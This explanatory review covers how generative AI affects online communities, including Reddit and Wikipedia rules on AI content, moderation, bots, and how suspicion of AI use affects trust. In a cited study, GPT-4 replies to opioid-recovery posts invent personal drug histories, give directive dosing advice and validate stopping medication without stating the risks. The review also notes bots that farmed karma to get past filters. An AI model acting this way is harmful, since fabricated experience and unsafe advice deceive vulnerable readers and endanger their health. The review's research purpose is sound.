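# Generative AI in online communities: effects on norms, participation and conflict, and on marginalized groups

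## What are online communities, and how does generative AI enter them?

An online community is a group of people who meet on a website or app, write most of what appears there themselves and form relationships by doing so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Infused Interactive Systems for Online Communities*, include question-and-answer sites, Facebook groups, gaming guilds, fan forums and Wikipedia. Such communities became prominent in the 1990s, and some now have tens of millions of members. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, is much newer to them. Its best-known form, the chatbot, runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Content that such a model produces wholly or largely by itself is called AI-generated, whether or not anyone discloses it.

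### How a forum works

On Reddit, any user can open a subreddit, a forum on one topic with its own rules. Members post, other members comment, and readers vote each contribution up or down, which affects how many people see it. Birchall (2026) reports in *Reddit COO targets 1 billion users* that the site has more than 120 million daily users and over 100,000 active communities.

Volunteer moderators do most of the governing. They write a subreddit's rules, remove posts that break them and ban repeat offenders. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) reports roughly 60,000 moderators and about 400 paid administrators. There are fewer moderators than communities, so some moderators must run several. Large forums need many moderators. In May 2025, r/science had over 1,500 for 34.3 million members, according to *Language, Place, and Social Media*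 (2026).

Reddit's *Content Policy* forbids harassment, hate based on identity, vote manipulation and deceptive impersonation everywhere on the site, and paid staff enforce it. Subreddits add rules of their own. r/newzealand has eleven, and its moderators exclude even material from New Zealand sources if the subject is unrelated to the country. Volunteer moderators also have some leverage over Reddit. In 2023 more than 7,000 subreddits went private to protest new fees for programs that use the site's data.

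Wikipedia arranges the same layers differently. Its editors work on one shared article instead of posting replies, and they settle disputes by discussion on a separate talk page. The editing community appoints its own administrators, who can delete pages, protect them from changes and block users. The English edition has about 800 administrators and 55.7 million registered accounts.

Facebook groups are larger still. *Supporting Online Communities When They're Needed Most* (Facebook, 2020) reported 1.8 billion monthly users and more than 70 million people who help to run groups. Group administrators set local rules, and members can cite the relevant rule when they report a post, a feature announced in *New Tools to Help Community Builders Manage and Nurture Their Groups* (Facebook, 2021). Facebook reviews administrators' appeals when it penalizes something in their group. *Tiered Anonymity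 on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* says that Facebook has nothing like Reddit's self-government. That seems fair for the main feed but not for groups, where administrators set the rules and, in private groups, decide who gets in.

### Rules and norms

A norm is a shared expectation about how members should behave. Moderators write some norms down as rules, while others exist only in members' understanding. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020), a study of comments on the programming site Stack Overflow, distinguishes rules from unwritten norms by how they are enforced. People in authority punish members who break rules, while other members enforce unwritten norms and may let violations pass. Newcomers therefore struggle to work out what a community expects.

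What people approve of (injunctive norms, in psychology) can also differ from what they do (descriptive norms), a distinction that *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) applies to the debate forum r/ChangeMyView. In *Collective Intelligence Online*, Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) show how far practice can diverge from written rules. Working with Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, they spent two to four hours with each of 39 moderators and members in 13 communities. One of these, a UFO server on the chat platform Discord, banned spam and personal attacks but had a "conflict-resolution" channel where members called each other names for hours and moderators stepped in only against racist slurs, stereotypes and bullying. All 13 communities had some outlet of this kind, such as a weekly day for self-promotion on a subreddit that otherwise banned it. An AI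 moderator given only the UFO server's rule page would have shut the channel down.

Researchers can also use votes to find unwritten norms. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), three coders took 50 posts from five subreddits, choosing those with the widest spread of comment scores, and compared the popular comments with the unpopular ones to infer what each community wanted. Votes are a noisy measure of norms, since a comment may score low merely because it came late and few people saw it.

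### Why a few people write most of it

Participation means who posts, how much, how evenly members share the posting and who gets a reply. It is uneven in large communities. A tiny minority of Wikipedia's editors produce most of its content. On forums, a rule of thumb called the 90-9-1 rule holds that 90% of visitors only read, 9% post occasionally and 1% write most of the content, though the real proportions vary by site.

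Reading takes a minute and carries no risk, while posting takes more effort and exposes the writer to downvotes or ridicule. One good answer can serve thousands of readers, most of whom then have nothing to add. Regulars know the community, so posting is easier for them than for newcomers. Site design can widen the gap between frequent posters and everyone else. Many subreddits block posts from accounts that are new or have little karma, the score a user earns from other people's votes. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that ranking posts by engagement can let small groups of extreme users crowd out the moderate majority.

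People also stay silent for reasons other than convenience. Goldberg and colleagues point to harassment, which disproportionately affects women and historically marginalized groups and sometimes keeps them out of public discussion. A count of posts doesn't show who is silent or why, and the total can rise while the number of people posting falls. This suggests, but does not prove, that a few prolific automated accounts could change the feel of a forum with many thousands of readers.

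### Measuring hostility

Toxicity is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Because there are often too many comments to read, researchers usually score them with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The standard choice has been Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. A higher score means that more readers would probably object to the comment, not necessarily that it is more severe. Researchers choose a cut-off and count the comments that score above it.

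Such scores are most misleading when meaning depends on who is speaking. In a subreddit about gender and identity, Abonizio and colleagues followed a moderator's decision on a long personal story that contained the words "I'm a real woman." The phrase could affirm the writer's identity or disparage trans women. The moderator looked up the writer's history, found activity in anti-trans forums and removed the comment. A classifier given only the sentence would have little basis for flagging it.

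*Building Solidarity Amid Hostility* (Payne, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes activists who have reclaimed "fat" as a neutral description of themselves. A model that learned the word mainly as an insult could wrongly score their conversations as abuse, although the interview study did not test this.

Continuity is also a problem. Perspective's makers retrained the model without notice, which changed researchers' results, and outsiders who found disparities in its scores could not inspect the model to explain them. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to use it to rerun older measurements.

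Derailment is the point at which a civil conversation turns into personal attacks. It develops over a sequence of comments, so scoring a single comment cannot capture it. Researchers typically collect threads that open politely, find the first attack in each and compare those threads with similar ones that stayed civil. They can identify attacks using human readers, a classifier or records of comments that moderators removed for hostility. Removals also reflect differences between moderators. Abonizio and colleagues saw two moderators reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on their standing in the community. Escalation is a broader term for a dispute becoming more hostile, drawing in more people or spreading to other communities.

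### Marginalized groups, peripheral communities and boundaries

A marginalized group consists of people with less social power because of race, gender, sexuality, disability, language, illness or similar status. A peripheral community is small, little known or far from a platform's main language and audience. Many groups are both, but a group can be one without the other. Women have less social power than men in many settings, yet Birchall reports that they make up more than half of Reddit's users in the United Kingdom, the site's second-largest national audience, so they are not peripheral there. The UFO server is peripheral because its subject is niche, but its members are not marginalized for their interest in UFOs. They may be teased about it, but they do not lose healthcare or jobs over it.

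Boundary erosion is a community's loss of control over who enters, who speaks for it and where its members' words appear. A hobby forum can tolerate a good deal of it, but a group for people who face stigma may be unusable unless it controls its boundary. Payne and colleagues interviewed twelve fat people in 2021. In online groups, they had learned to deal with hostile doctors and to blame the design of society rather than their own bodies for their difficulties. They had also faced harassment, and coped by mocking trolls, checking on people under attack and founding their own communities. Payne and colleagues recommend that designers support selective visibility, which lets allies find a person without exposing that person to everyone. Such a group needs to control entry because one hostile member can carry confidences out of it. It also needs to control where members' words appear, because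 a remark made among people who share an experience reads differently to a stranger or in a search result.

Rapid growth can also weaken a community's boundaries. One subreddit that Abonizio and colleagues studied grew from 15 million to 20 million people in about a month, and many of the new commenters had never read the rules. The moderators responded by limiting comments on some troubled posts to people who had been active for a while.

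### Four routes for AI

Generative AI is hardest to see from outside when members use it to write their own posts. Someone asks a chatbot to draft a reply, fix the grammar or translate, then posts the result under their own name, and other members see only the finished text. The 77 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed include several tools built for this. One, from 2020, shows the writer relevant examples, recommends changes and evaluates the draft. A general chatbot can now do the same for any forum.

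Platforms can also build generative AI into their own products, with features such as reply suggestions, rule checks and generative search. Generative search retrieves posts and combines them into one answer, as Reddit Answers does. In May 2026 Meta released Forum, an app for Facebook groups, without a public announcement. A spokesperson described it as one of many public product tests (Kuo, *Meta Platforms Quietly Releases New App for Facebook Groups*). PPC Land reports that Forum's Ask tab answers questions using discussions from across the user's groups. People may then see part of a member's post in a summary, without the thread around it. Reddit's posts also reach other companies, because in 2024 Reddit licensed its archive to Google and OpenAI.

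AI agents are programs built on language models that post or act on a site by themselves. Online communities already had many older, simpler bots. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) traced 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots and sorted them into 18 types. AutoModerator, the site's official rule-enforcing bot, has commented more than 600 million times. Some of the bots ran GPT-2, an early language model, to imitate members of various subreddits and talk to one another in forums set aside for the purpose.

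Hidden agents are much harder to count. Sun and colleagues included only accounts with at least ten votes on a bot-ranking site, and they acknowledge that covert bots often disappear before collecting that many. Reddit now requires verification from accounts it flags as possibly automated, according to Global Dating Insights' coverage of the company's July 2026 spam update.

Personal agents fall between writing tools and bots. A user authorizes the agent to act through the user's own accounts, which may include reading messages, browsing and posting. On a forum, its comments would carry a real member's name and history. The account would pass a check for human ownership even if no human had read the comment. This follows from how such agents work, but Sun and colleagues' data cannot show how common it is, because their list depends on users spotting that an account is a bot.

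Private chatbots can change a forum even when no one uses them there. People ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked strangers online, so the questions and answers never appear in public. Stack Overflow's decline is the best-known suspected case. For Reddit, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports 130.3 million daily users and a fall in visits from search of more than a million a week in October. People turning to chatbots could explain that fall, but so could a change in how Google ranks Reddit's pages, so the figures are weak evidence about the cause.

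### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Studies that count written rules can cover thousands of communities and show when rules changed. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, collected 10,183 snapshots of rule pages from 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and July 2023. They found that growing communities add rules whether or not their peers do, and rarely remove them. But rule pages don't show whether anyone enforces the rules, and the UFO server would look stricter on paper than it is. The rules were also sorted only roughly, by a language model that matched the majority of human coders 67% of the time, though the humans agreed with one another only a little better. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, linked rules to members' opinions, using 67,545 rules from 5,225 communities. They found that members'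 view of how their community is run improves after a new rule, but the improvement fades. However, moderators choose when to add a rule, so whatever prompted it may also have changed members' opinions.

Researchers can learn from interviews what members mean and fear, which they cannot learn from counts. But samples of 12 or 39 people are too small to estimate rates, and people who agree to talk may be unusual. Many moderators, for example, were wary of Abonizio and colleagues because of the link to AI research. People also describe their own conduct inaccurately. Moderators in that study said they always respected their rules, but the researchers then saw them bend those rules.

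Lab experiments are better at establishing cause. If researchers decide at random who gets an AI tool, any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the tool. But lab experiments are less realistic, since strangers who will never meet again have no reputation to protect and no shared history. Experiments on live sites are more realistic. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* describes one in which J. Nathan Matias randomized announcements of the rules in r/science discussions and found that visible rules prevented unruly and harassing conversations.

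In a platform audit, researchers probe a live system with prepared questions or test accounts and record its responses. This directly tests how a feature like Ask treats posts from a particular group. But the company can change the system the next day, and an audit does not show what members do with the answers.

In a simulation, language models play the members of a mock forum. Researchers can then try things they could not do to real people, such as flooding a support group with hostile agents. The results show how the models behave, and they are evidence about people only to the extent that someone has checked the models against real members.

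## How do communities change their rules when AI-written posts arrive?

Reddit has largely left each subreddit to decide what to do about AI-generated posts, so the rules that moderators wrote after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 roughly show which communities objected, and to what. English Wikipedia needed one policy for all its editors, and it took more than three years to reach a general ban.

### Counting AI rules on Reddit

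For *AI Rules?* (2025), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected the published rules of the subreddits on Reddit's public list of communities, once in July 2023 and again in November 2024. The list covers public subreddits with more than ten subscribers, and each collection included over 300,000 of them. The researchers measured change in the 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared both times.

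There were too many rules to read by hand, so the researchers used a language model to classify them. Two researchers first labelled 100 subreddits themselves, deciding whether any rule explicitly governed AI tools or their output. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the same task. Its agreement with their labels was 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which they considered too low. One mistake was counting r/MealPrepSunday's ban on bots as an AI rule. The researchers added examples of such mistakes to the model's instructions, and after three rounds agreement reached 0.95.

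In July 2023, 1,348 of the subreddits (0.6%) had an AI rule, and by November 2024, 2,808 (1.2%) did. These shares are small partly because more than two-thirds of subreddits publish no rules. Among those that do, the share with an AI rule rose from about 2% to about 4%.

Larger subreddits are much more likely to have AI rules. Of the biggest 1%, 8.4% had one at the first count and 17.1% at the second. The biggest tenth accounted for about 1,750 of the 2,808 subreddits with AI rules in 2024. Large forums attract more spam and their members know one another less well, so moderators have more reason to write rules down. Age matters less, but among subreddits of similar size, newer ones were more likely to have an AI rule, perhaps because anyone drafting rules in 2024 already had AI in mind.

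The census probably undercounts. It covers only the rules field on a subreddit's page, so it misses policies that moderators announce in a post or keep on a wiki page, and forums that remove AI text under an older rule against plagiarism. It also stops in November 2024. Van Koevering and colleagues found that subreddits rarely remove rules, so the share is probably higher now, but the census can't show by how much.

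### Why celebrity forums have AI rules and support groups mostly don't

Lloyd and colleagues also had the model sort the 99,969 subreddits that published rules in 2024 by topic and purpose. The table shows the breakdown for subreddits with an AI rule and for those with only other rules. A subreddit can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of subreddit | Among those with an AI rule | Among those without one |
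|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| Art | 13.0% | 2.4% |
| Sharing things members make or find | 73.8% | 51.7% |
| Social support | 4.4% | 10.3% |

About 57% of the 4,458 AI rules concerned images or art, and fewer than 7% mentioned text. Celebrity forums already had a problem with doctored photographs, and 77% of their AI rules cover fakes, often alongside Photoshop edits and low-resolution images. AI rules in art forums more often deal with copyright and attribution. A subreddit for photographs that accidentally resemble Wes Anderson's films requires that the photos be real.

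Of the AI rules, 55% are flat bans, 24% are bans with exceptions, and 18% ask people to disclose that they used AI. One forum accepts AI-written salsa recipes as long as the poster makes the salsa and photographs it. Moderators' most common reasons were that AI content is low in quality (13% of rules), inauthentic (12%) or low in effort (11%). Ethics was a reason in only 3% of rules, and inaccuracy in fewer than 1%. At least 40% of rules included none of the reasons the researchers coded for.

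Lloyd and colleagues think support groups can object to AI without having a rule about it, so the bottom row of the table is not evidence that they accept it. Moderators usually write a rule after an incident, so a rule is evidence that members once disagreed. A support group whose members all assume they are talking to people may never need a rule that says so. One subreddit for introverts, for instance, asks for "authentic connections" in its rules but has no rule about AI.

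That is plausible, but the data fit other explanations too. Support groups mostly post text, and AI text is harder to notice than an AI picture, so there may appear to be fewer incidents because members miss them. The comparison by topic and purpose also didn't adjust for subscriber numbers. If support groups tend to be small, size would account for part of the gap.

### What moderators objected to

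Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed fifteen moderators about their reasons for restricting AI. The interviews took place in the summer of 2023, but the paper came out in November 2025. Together the moderators ran more than 100 subreddits, ranging from under ten members to over 32 million. The researchers deliberately recruited from communities that restricted AI, mostly large ones, and left out those that had embraced it.

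Nine moderators complained about the quality of AI answers, which they found general, repetitive and prone to hedging. Four who ran forums devoted to accurate information worried about invented facts. A moderator of r/AskHistorians, where people with a serious knowledge of history answer questions at length, was especially bothered by fake citations, because they make an answer look well researched and so make it more likely to fool readers.

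Ten moderators objected for social reasons. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, but if ChatGPT wrote the opinion, there is nobody to persuade. Six moderators ran forums where members practise a skill, and they saw the effort as the purpose. r/WritingPrompts exists to help people get better at writing fiction, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's story has not practised, however good the story is.

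Better models can address the complaint about quality, but the complaint about human connection doesn't depend on how good the text is. The interviews suggest that opposition will persist in some communities even as models improve. The written rules alone could suggest that it will fade, because they mention quality far more often than human connection.

Eight moderators were worried about governance, the work of running their communities. AI makes old kinds of abuse easier to carry out and harder to spot. Bots using ChatGPT attacked r/AskHistorians, and its moderators had to ask Reddit's staff to stop the attack. A moderator of r/news described accounts that built up enough karma through automated comments to get past the filters on new users, then tried to sway discussion of a story. On r/CryptoCurrency, promoters posted AI-written "research" on the coins they were selling.

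The moderators disagreed about which uses of AI to allow. r/WritingPrompts bans every use. A moderator of r/changemyview would accept an argument that was really the poster's own, "just sort of juiced up by ChatGPT." A moderator of r/AskHistorians saw nothing wrong with a hypothetical expert on German history writing an answer in German and having ChatGPT translate it. Three moderators said AI could help people who aren't fluent in English take part.

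Communities also often changed their minds. r/CryptoCurrency at first allowed posts partly written by AI if the author disclosed it. Many authors didn't, quality fell, and members voted for a ban. At r/museum, an art forum, users asked for a ban. The moderators later relaxed it, and other users protested.

### Why enforcement is slow

A member can produce a long AI answer in seconds, but a moderator has to read all of it, and often has to know the subject, to decide whether it breaks a rule. Interviewees described this imbalance as the main drawback of having an AI rule.

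Twelve of the fifteen moderators looked for phrases or patterns typical of AI writing. Six checked the poster's history for sudden changes in writing style. Four noticed when an answer didn't sound like the rest of their forum. Four relied on their knowledge of the subject. The r/museum moderator said nobody is likely to discover a new sixteenth-century French painter, so a post about one would look odd.

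Software saved moderators only limited time. Six moderators pasted suspicious posts into AI detectors, but none relied on the results alone. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts found that one detector flagged every poem. Some moderators programmed AutoModerator to flag posts with warning signs they had chosen, so that a person could read them. Because a wrong accusation can drive away an innocent member, moderators often watched an account for a while or talked to its owner before banning anyone.

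Seven moderators said that AI posts became less common after their community made a rule about them. The rules may have deterred members who read rules and want to follow them. But the moderators could count only the AI posts they spotted, so they would have seen the same drop if people had become better at hiding their use of AI. The r/news moderator whose words gave the paper its title acknowledged this.

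All of this describes the first year after ChatGPT, when some of the moderators thought the problem was already easing. By May 2025, however, Reddit's chief executive said unwanted AI content was the worry he heard most often from users and moderators. Moderators in 2023 looked for clumsy, repetitive prose and obvious factual errors. Newer models produce these less often, so the same methods probably catch less now. More recent evidence comes from Wikipedia, where editors have the advantage of being able to check a text against its sources.

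### Wikipedia's ban on AI-written article text

In 2023, Wikipedia's English-language editors considered banning AI but decided a ban would be too harsh, since some of them found chatbots useful. That year, volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find poor AI text and repair or remove it. They keep a guide to the signs of AI writing and a noticeboard for reporting it. Some signs are stylistic, such as too many dashes. Others are closer to proof, such as a citation to a source that doesn't exist or a stray remark from the chatbot about its last training update.

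Wikipedia's editors then tightened their rules in stages. In August 2025 they adopted a "speedy deletion" rule that let administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it was obviously machine-made and unchecked, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. On November 24, 2025, they adopted a short guideline against using language models to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline left a large gap because it did not cover pasting AI paragraphs into existing articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

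Wikipedia editors agreed that they needed a stronger rule well before they agreed on its wording. Earlier proposals failed because people found them either too vague or too rigid, according to an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). Meanwhile, reports to administrators increasingly concerned AI text, and editors "were being overwhelmed," according to a comment in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new guideline, told Adair that an agent can run all day and do damage on a scale no human editor could match.

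Wikipedia's guideline passed on March 20, 2026, by 40 votes to 2, according to Quartz. It prohibits using a language model to generate or rewrite content in new or existing articles. The stated reason is that such text often violates the site's core content policies, including the requirement that sources support what an article says.

There are two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and accept some after checking them, provided that the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, but they must know the language well enough to check the result and look at the original's sources. The first exception soon became narrower. In the days after the vote, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models used the word "refinements," but by March 27 the text in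 Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits."

The guideline is also meant to protect human writers who happen to sound like a chatbot. Editors need more than signs of style to justify a sanction, and the guideline tells them to consider whether the text meets the content policies and what else the person has recently edited. Checking the content makes Wikipedia's rule easier to apply fairly than most of Reddit's, because an editor can open the cited source and see whether it supports the sentence, while a moderator who suspects a personal story has little to check it against.

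Checking sources also seems to be a good way to find AI text, at least so far. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, held a panel on the subject in September 2026. Sage Ross, its chief technology officer, said there that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to tie a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, reported that every student text a detector had flagged as AI-written failed Wikipedia's test of verifiability when checked. The detector is made by Pangram Labs, whose chief executive was also on the panel. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) also describes a test in which the organization ran the detector on years of old student work and got no hits from before late 2022. This suggests that false alarms are rare in student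 writing of that kind, but it doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses.

Checking is still slow, and Wikipedia editors complain about it much as Reddit moderators do. Wikipedia's essay on large language models refers to an informal "social contract" under which editors put real effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. AI lets contributors skip that effort but leaves other editors with the same amount of checking. Ross made a related point about trust. Editors used to judge unfamiliar contributors partly by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject, and AI has made both easy to fake.

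Not everyone agrees with the guideline. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that it isn't strict enough. In 2023, others, including Richard Knipel, had worried that the community was becoming too resistant to change. Knipel had used ChatGPT to draft an article in December 2022. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, sided with the ban in June 2026. He thought newer models invent less but still considered the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). Editors who agree to ban AI text can still use AI for other tasks. Wales had suggested using it to point out missing information in articles, and Wiki Education teaches new editors to use it to find sources.

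It is harder to say whether the ban has reduced AI text. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5% of 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 involved AI. Some covered harmless topics and may only have used AI for help with the writing, while others promoted businesses or political interests. The estimate predates the ban by nineteen months, so it is at best a baseline. A repeat of the study would need to include deleted pages, because faster deletion lowers the share of AI articles that survive, even if people submit as many as before.

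Editors have added software to back up the rule. Since December 2025 a filter has looked for edits that may contain AI text, and since September 2026 another has looked for citations that may come from a chatbot. Also in September 2026, English Wikipedia turned on a warning for people who paste in text carrying a chatbot's hidden formatting data. The warning should help with newcomers who don't know the rule, but anyone who knows about the warning can avoid it by retyping the text or removing the hidden data. The ban applies only to English Wikipedia. Other editions make their own rules, and the smallest have few people to enforce them.

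### When AI replies follow a community's norms

Most of these rules concern how a text was produced. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* instead examines how well AI text fits a community's existing norms, using five subreddits where people help one another recover from opioid use. These groups are a hard test because members' expectations are detailed and bad advice can injure someone.

The researchers began by listing the norms for replying to a person who asks for help. They started with the subreddits' 42 written rules and kept those about text replies. They drew unwritten norms from the comparison of popular and unpopular comments. They took further norms from the academic literature, where a search found 894 articles, of which 49 were relevant, and references in those led to another twelve. The combined list covers ethical conduct, the manner of giving support, the well-being of the person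 asking, and long-term relationships. The researchers did not test the last group because that would have required longer conversations.

Next they took 17,341 posts asking for help, written between January 2018 and September 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They gave GPT-4 each post with the subreddit's name and description, and asked for a reply appropriate for that subreddit. Then they had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, judge whether each reply followed each norm, with separate instructions for every norm. They chose a judge from a different company in case GPT-4 would favour its own style. To check the judge, people with relevant expertise labelled 50 replies for each norm. The judge's precision and recall, which measure how well it avoids false alarms and misses, ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

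GPT-4 did well on some norms. It avoided overloading a distressed person with information in 85.24% of replies, and it offered hope or reassurance in 60.27%. It almost never encouraged people to buy or sell anything. But 34.99% of replies broke the norm against directive advice, for instance by recommending a dose or a schedule for coming off medication. In 39.99% of replies, the support didn't match what the person needed. Some people who asked how to recover without medication got a list of medications. Only 5.14% of replies cited a credible source, and those that did were often vague about the source.

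The researchers suggest that GPT-4 followed written rules best because those rules were probably in its training data. But this doesn't explain why it broke the norm against directive advice, which was also in the written rules, in over a third of replies. The rules it kept most reliably, such as not advertising a clinic, were also the easiest to follow while being helpful.

A reply can score well on following a community's norms and still be harmful. Three of the researchers with clinical expertise read 50 posts and replies for each norm and found many cases where GPT-4 had followed a norm in a harmful way. Members value validation, so GPT-4 told someone who wanted to stop taking their medication that the feeling was "completely valid" and left out the risks. It also copied in-group words such as "addicts", which people in recovery may use jokingly about themselves but which can hurt when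 outsiders use them. In other cases, it hedged to avoid telling people what to do when they seemed to need urgent medical care.

In the most serious example, GPT-4 claimed lived experience it did not have. Members of these subreddits like replies from people who have been through the same thing. According to the judge, about 30% of GPT-4's replies met this norm, but GPT-4 has never taken a drug, so any personal history in them was invented. In one reply it claimed to have "been through the process of quitting subs," meaning Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction. In another it described a starting dose it had supposedly taken and advised the person to try less.

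A person's own story is useful in such a group because it shows that somebody in a similar position got through withdrawal, and it gives readers a reason to trust that person's account of it. When a machine makes up the story, the reply still appears to follow the norm of sharing personal experience and readers still trust it, but it is no longer evidence that anyone got through withdrawal. The norm never had to say that the experience must be real and the author human, because members took both for granted.

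The 30% figure is probably too high, because the judge sometimes counted sympathetic phrases such as "I completely understand your frustration" as claims of experience. The instructions may also have encouraged GPT-4 to invent experiences, since they called for a reply suited to the subreddit and didn't require GPT-4 to disclose that it was an AI. People who paste in a post and ask for a reply might well get the same result, but people who ask for corrections to their own draft probably wouldn't.

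The researchers didn't score human replies in the same way, so the study can't show whether GPT-4 gives directive advice more often than members do. They also used an old version of GPT-4, from June 2023, and current models may well cite sources more often or ask a question before suggesting a dose. Current models may also be less willing to invent a past, though the study can't show that. But a newer model still has no recovery of its own to describe, so it could satisfy this norm only by making one up or passing on somebody else's.

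## What happens when members suspect each other of using AI?

Readers of a recovery forum usually can't tell an invented story of withdrawal from a true one. Once they know that invented stories exist, they may doubt the true ones too, and the writer of a true story can do little to prove it. Suspicion can therefore change a community even if hardly anyone there uses AI.

### Does suspecting AI lower trust?

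*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with smart replies, the short ready-made answers that messaging apps suggest. The researchers had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy question by text for about seven minutes, and randomly chose who could use smart replies. Afterwards they explained what smart replies were and asked participants how often they thought their partner had used them. The more a participant thought their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative and more dominant the partner seemed, and the less close the participant felt to them. This held even after the researchers adjusted for how much the partner had really used them.

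Actual AI use had the opposite effect. Partners who used more smart replies got better ratings for cooperation and closeness, perhaps because the suggestions tend to be cheerful. Participants couldn't see which messages were smart replies, and their guesses were only weakly accurate (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match). So some people were rated lower because they were wrongly suspected of using AI, while others got better ratings with help from smart replies their partners hadn't noticed.

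Random assignment supports the finding that using smart replies has benefits, but the link between suspected use and dislike is only a correlation. Participants guessed whether their partner had used smart replies at the end, just after the researchers had explained what they were. Someone who had found a partner cold might then have blamed the software, in which case the dislike came before the suspicion.

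Researchers can get around this by telling randomly chosen people that a message came from an AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, did so with 647 Americans, who judged the sender of an email in an imagined situation. People who were sure the sender had used AI thought much worse of the sender than people who were sure the sender had written it alone. A third group, who were told nothing about AI, gave almost the same ratings as the second group.

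A fourth group was told that the sender might have used AI. A reader who weighs the odds should rate such an email between one known to be human-written and one known to be AI-written. For example, if those would get 6 and 2 points (invented numbers), a reader who thinks the chances are even should give 4. The fourth group's ratings were too generous for realistic odds, although 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages themselves in the previous two weeks. Most people, then, don't seem to start out suspicious. On a forum, a rule against AI or a thread accusing someone might make members start to wonder who is using it, but this is a guess, because Zhu and Molnar studied single emails.

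Later studies disagree on whether disclosing AI use lowers trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure lowered trust, whether or not participants already suspected AI use. But Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, found almost no effect when money was at stake. In their game, one player writes a message to win a second player's trust. The second player then decides how many points to send, the points triple on the way, and the first player chooses how many to return. Across two experiments with 1,637 people, messages written with AI help earned about as many points as unaided ones, even when the reader knew about the AI.

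The difference may depend on what readers want from a message. In a one-off deal between strangers, they want to know whether they will get their money back. An apology is supposed to show that somebody cares, and Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment in which people found an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive. The effect was smaller when the AI had only translated the text or corrected its grammar. If this explanation is right, suspicion should do more damage in a support group than in a printer repair forum. In *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust* (2026), 406 people answered questions about someone they remembered, which is closer to ordinary life. They trusted people less if they thought those people used AI, but this is again a correlation, and the distrust may have come first.

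### Whom people suspect

Many doubts probably never become accusations. *REALITYTEST* (2026) surveyed 503 adults in the United Kingdom and found that 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. It then gave 784 people in 49 countries imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They asked directly in only 31% of their replies. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. A forum member who has doubts about a sympathetic stranger faces a similar risk.

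When people do accuse someone in public, they often mean it as an insult. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) traced bot accusations on Twitter over several years and found that people increasingly used them to dehumanize opponents. Thirteen of the twenty largest groups of accused tweets in 2021 concerned politics. In some disputes, each side repeatedly called the other a bot.

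Private suspicion is harder to study, but Botometer's server logs provide a record of it. Botometer was a free tool from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 on how automated they seemed. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, obtained the logs from September 2020 to June 2023, which held about 251 million queries, nearly all from researchers' and developers' scripts. Elmas removed any requester who had ever made more than 500 queries in a day, then those who queried faster than a person could read the results, leaving about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts.

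The public mostly checked ordinary, established accounts. The median checked account was almost four years old and had 591 followers, compared with two years and 154 followers in a general sample of accounts. About 62% of checked accounts tweeted mainly in English, while 34% of tweets in the general sample were in English. Checked accounts were more likely to post about politics or cryptocurrency, or to promote something. They were only slightly more likely to have an automatic username, a name followed by a string of digits, which people associate with bots. Only 16.5% of checked accounts scored 0.8 or more, the range that researchers conventionally treat as indicating a bot.

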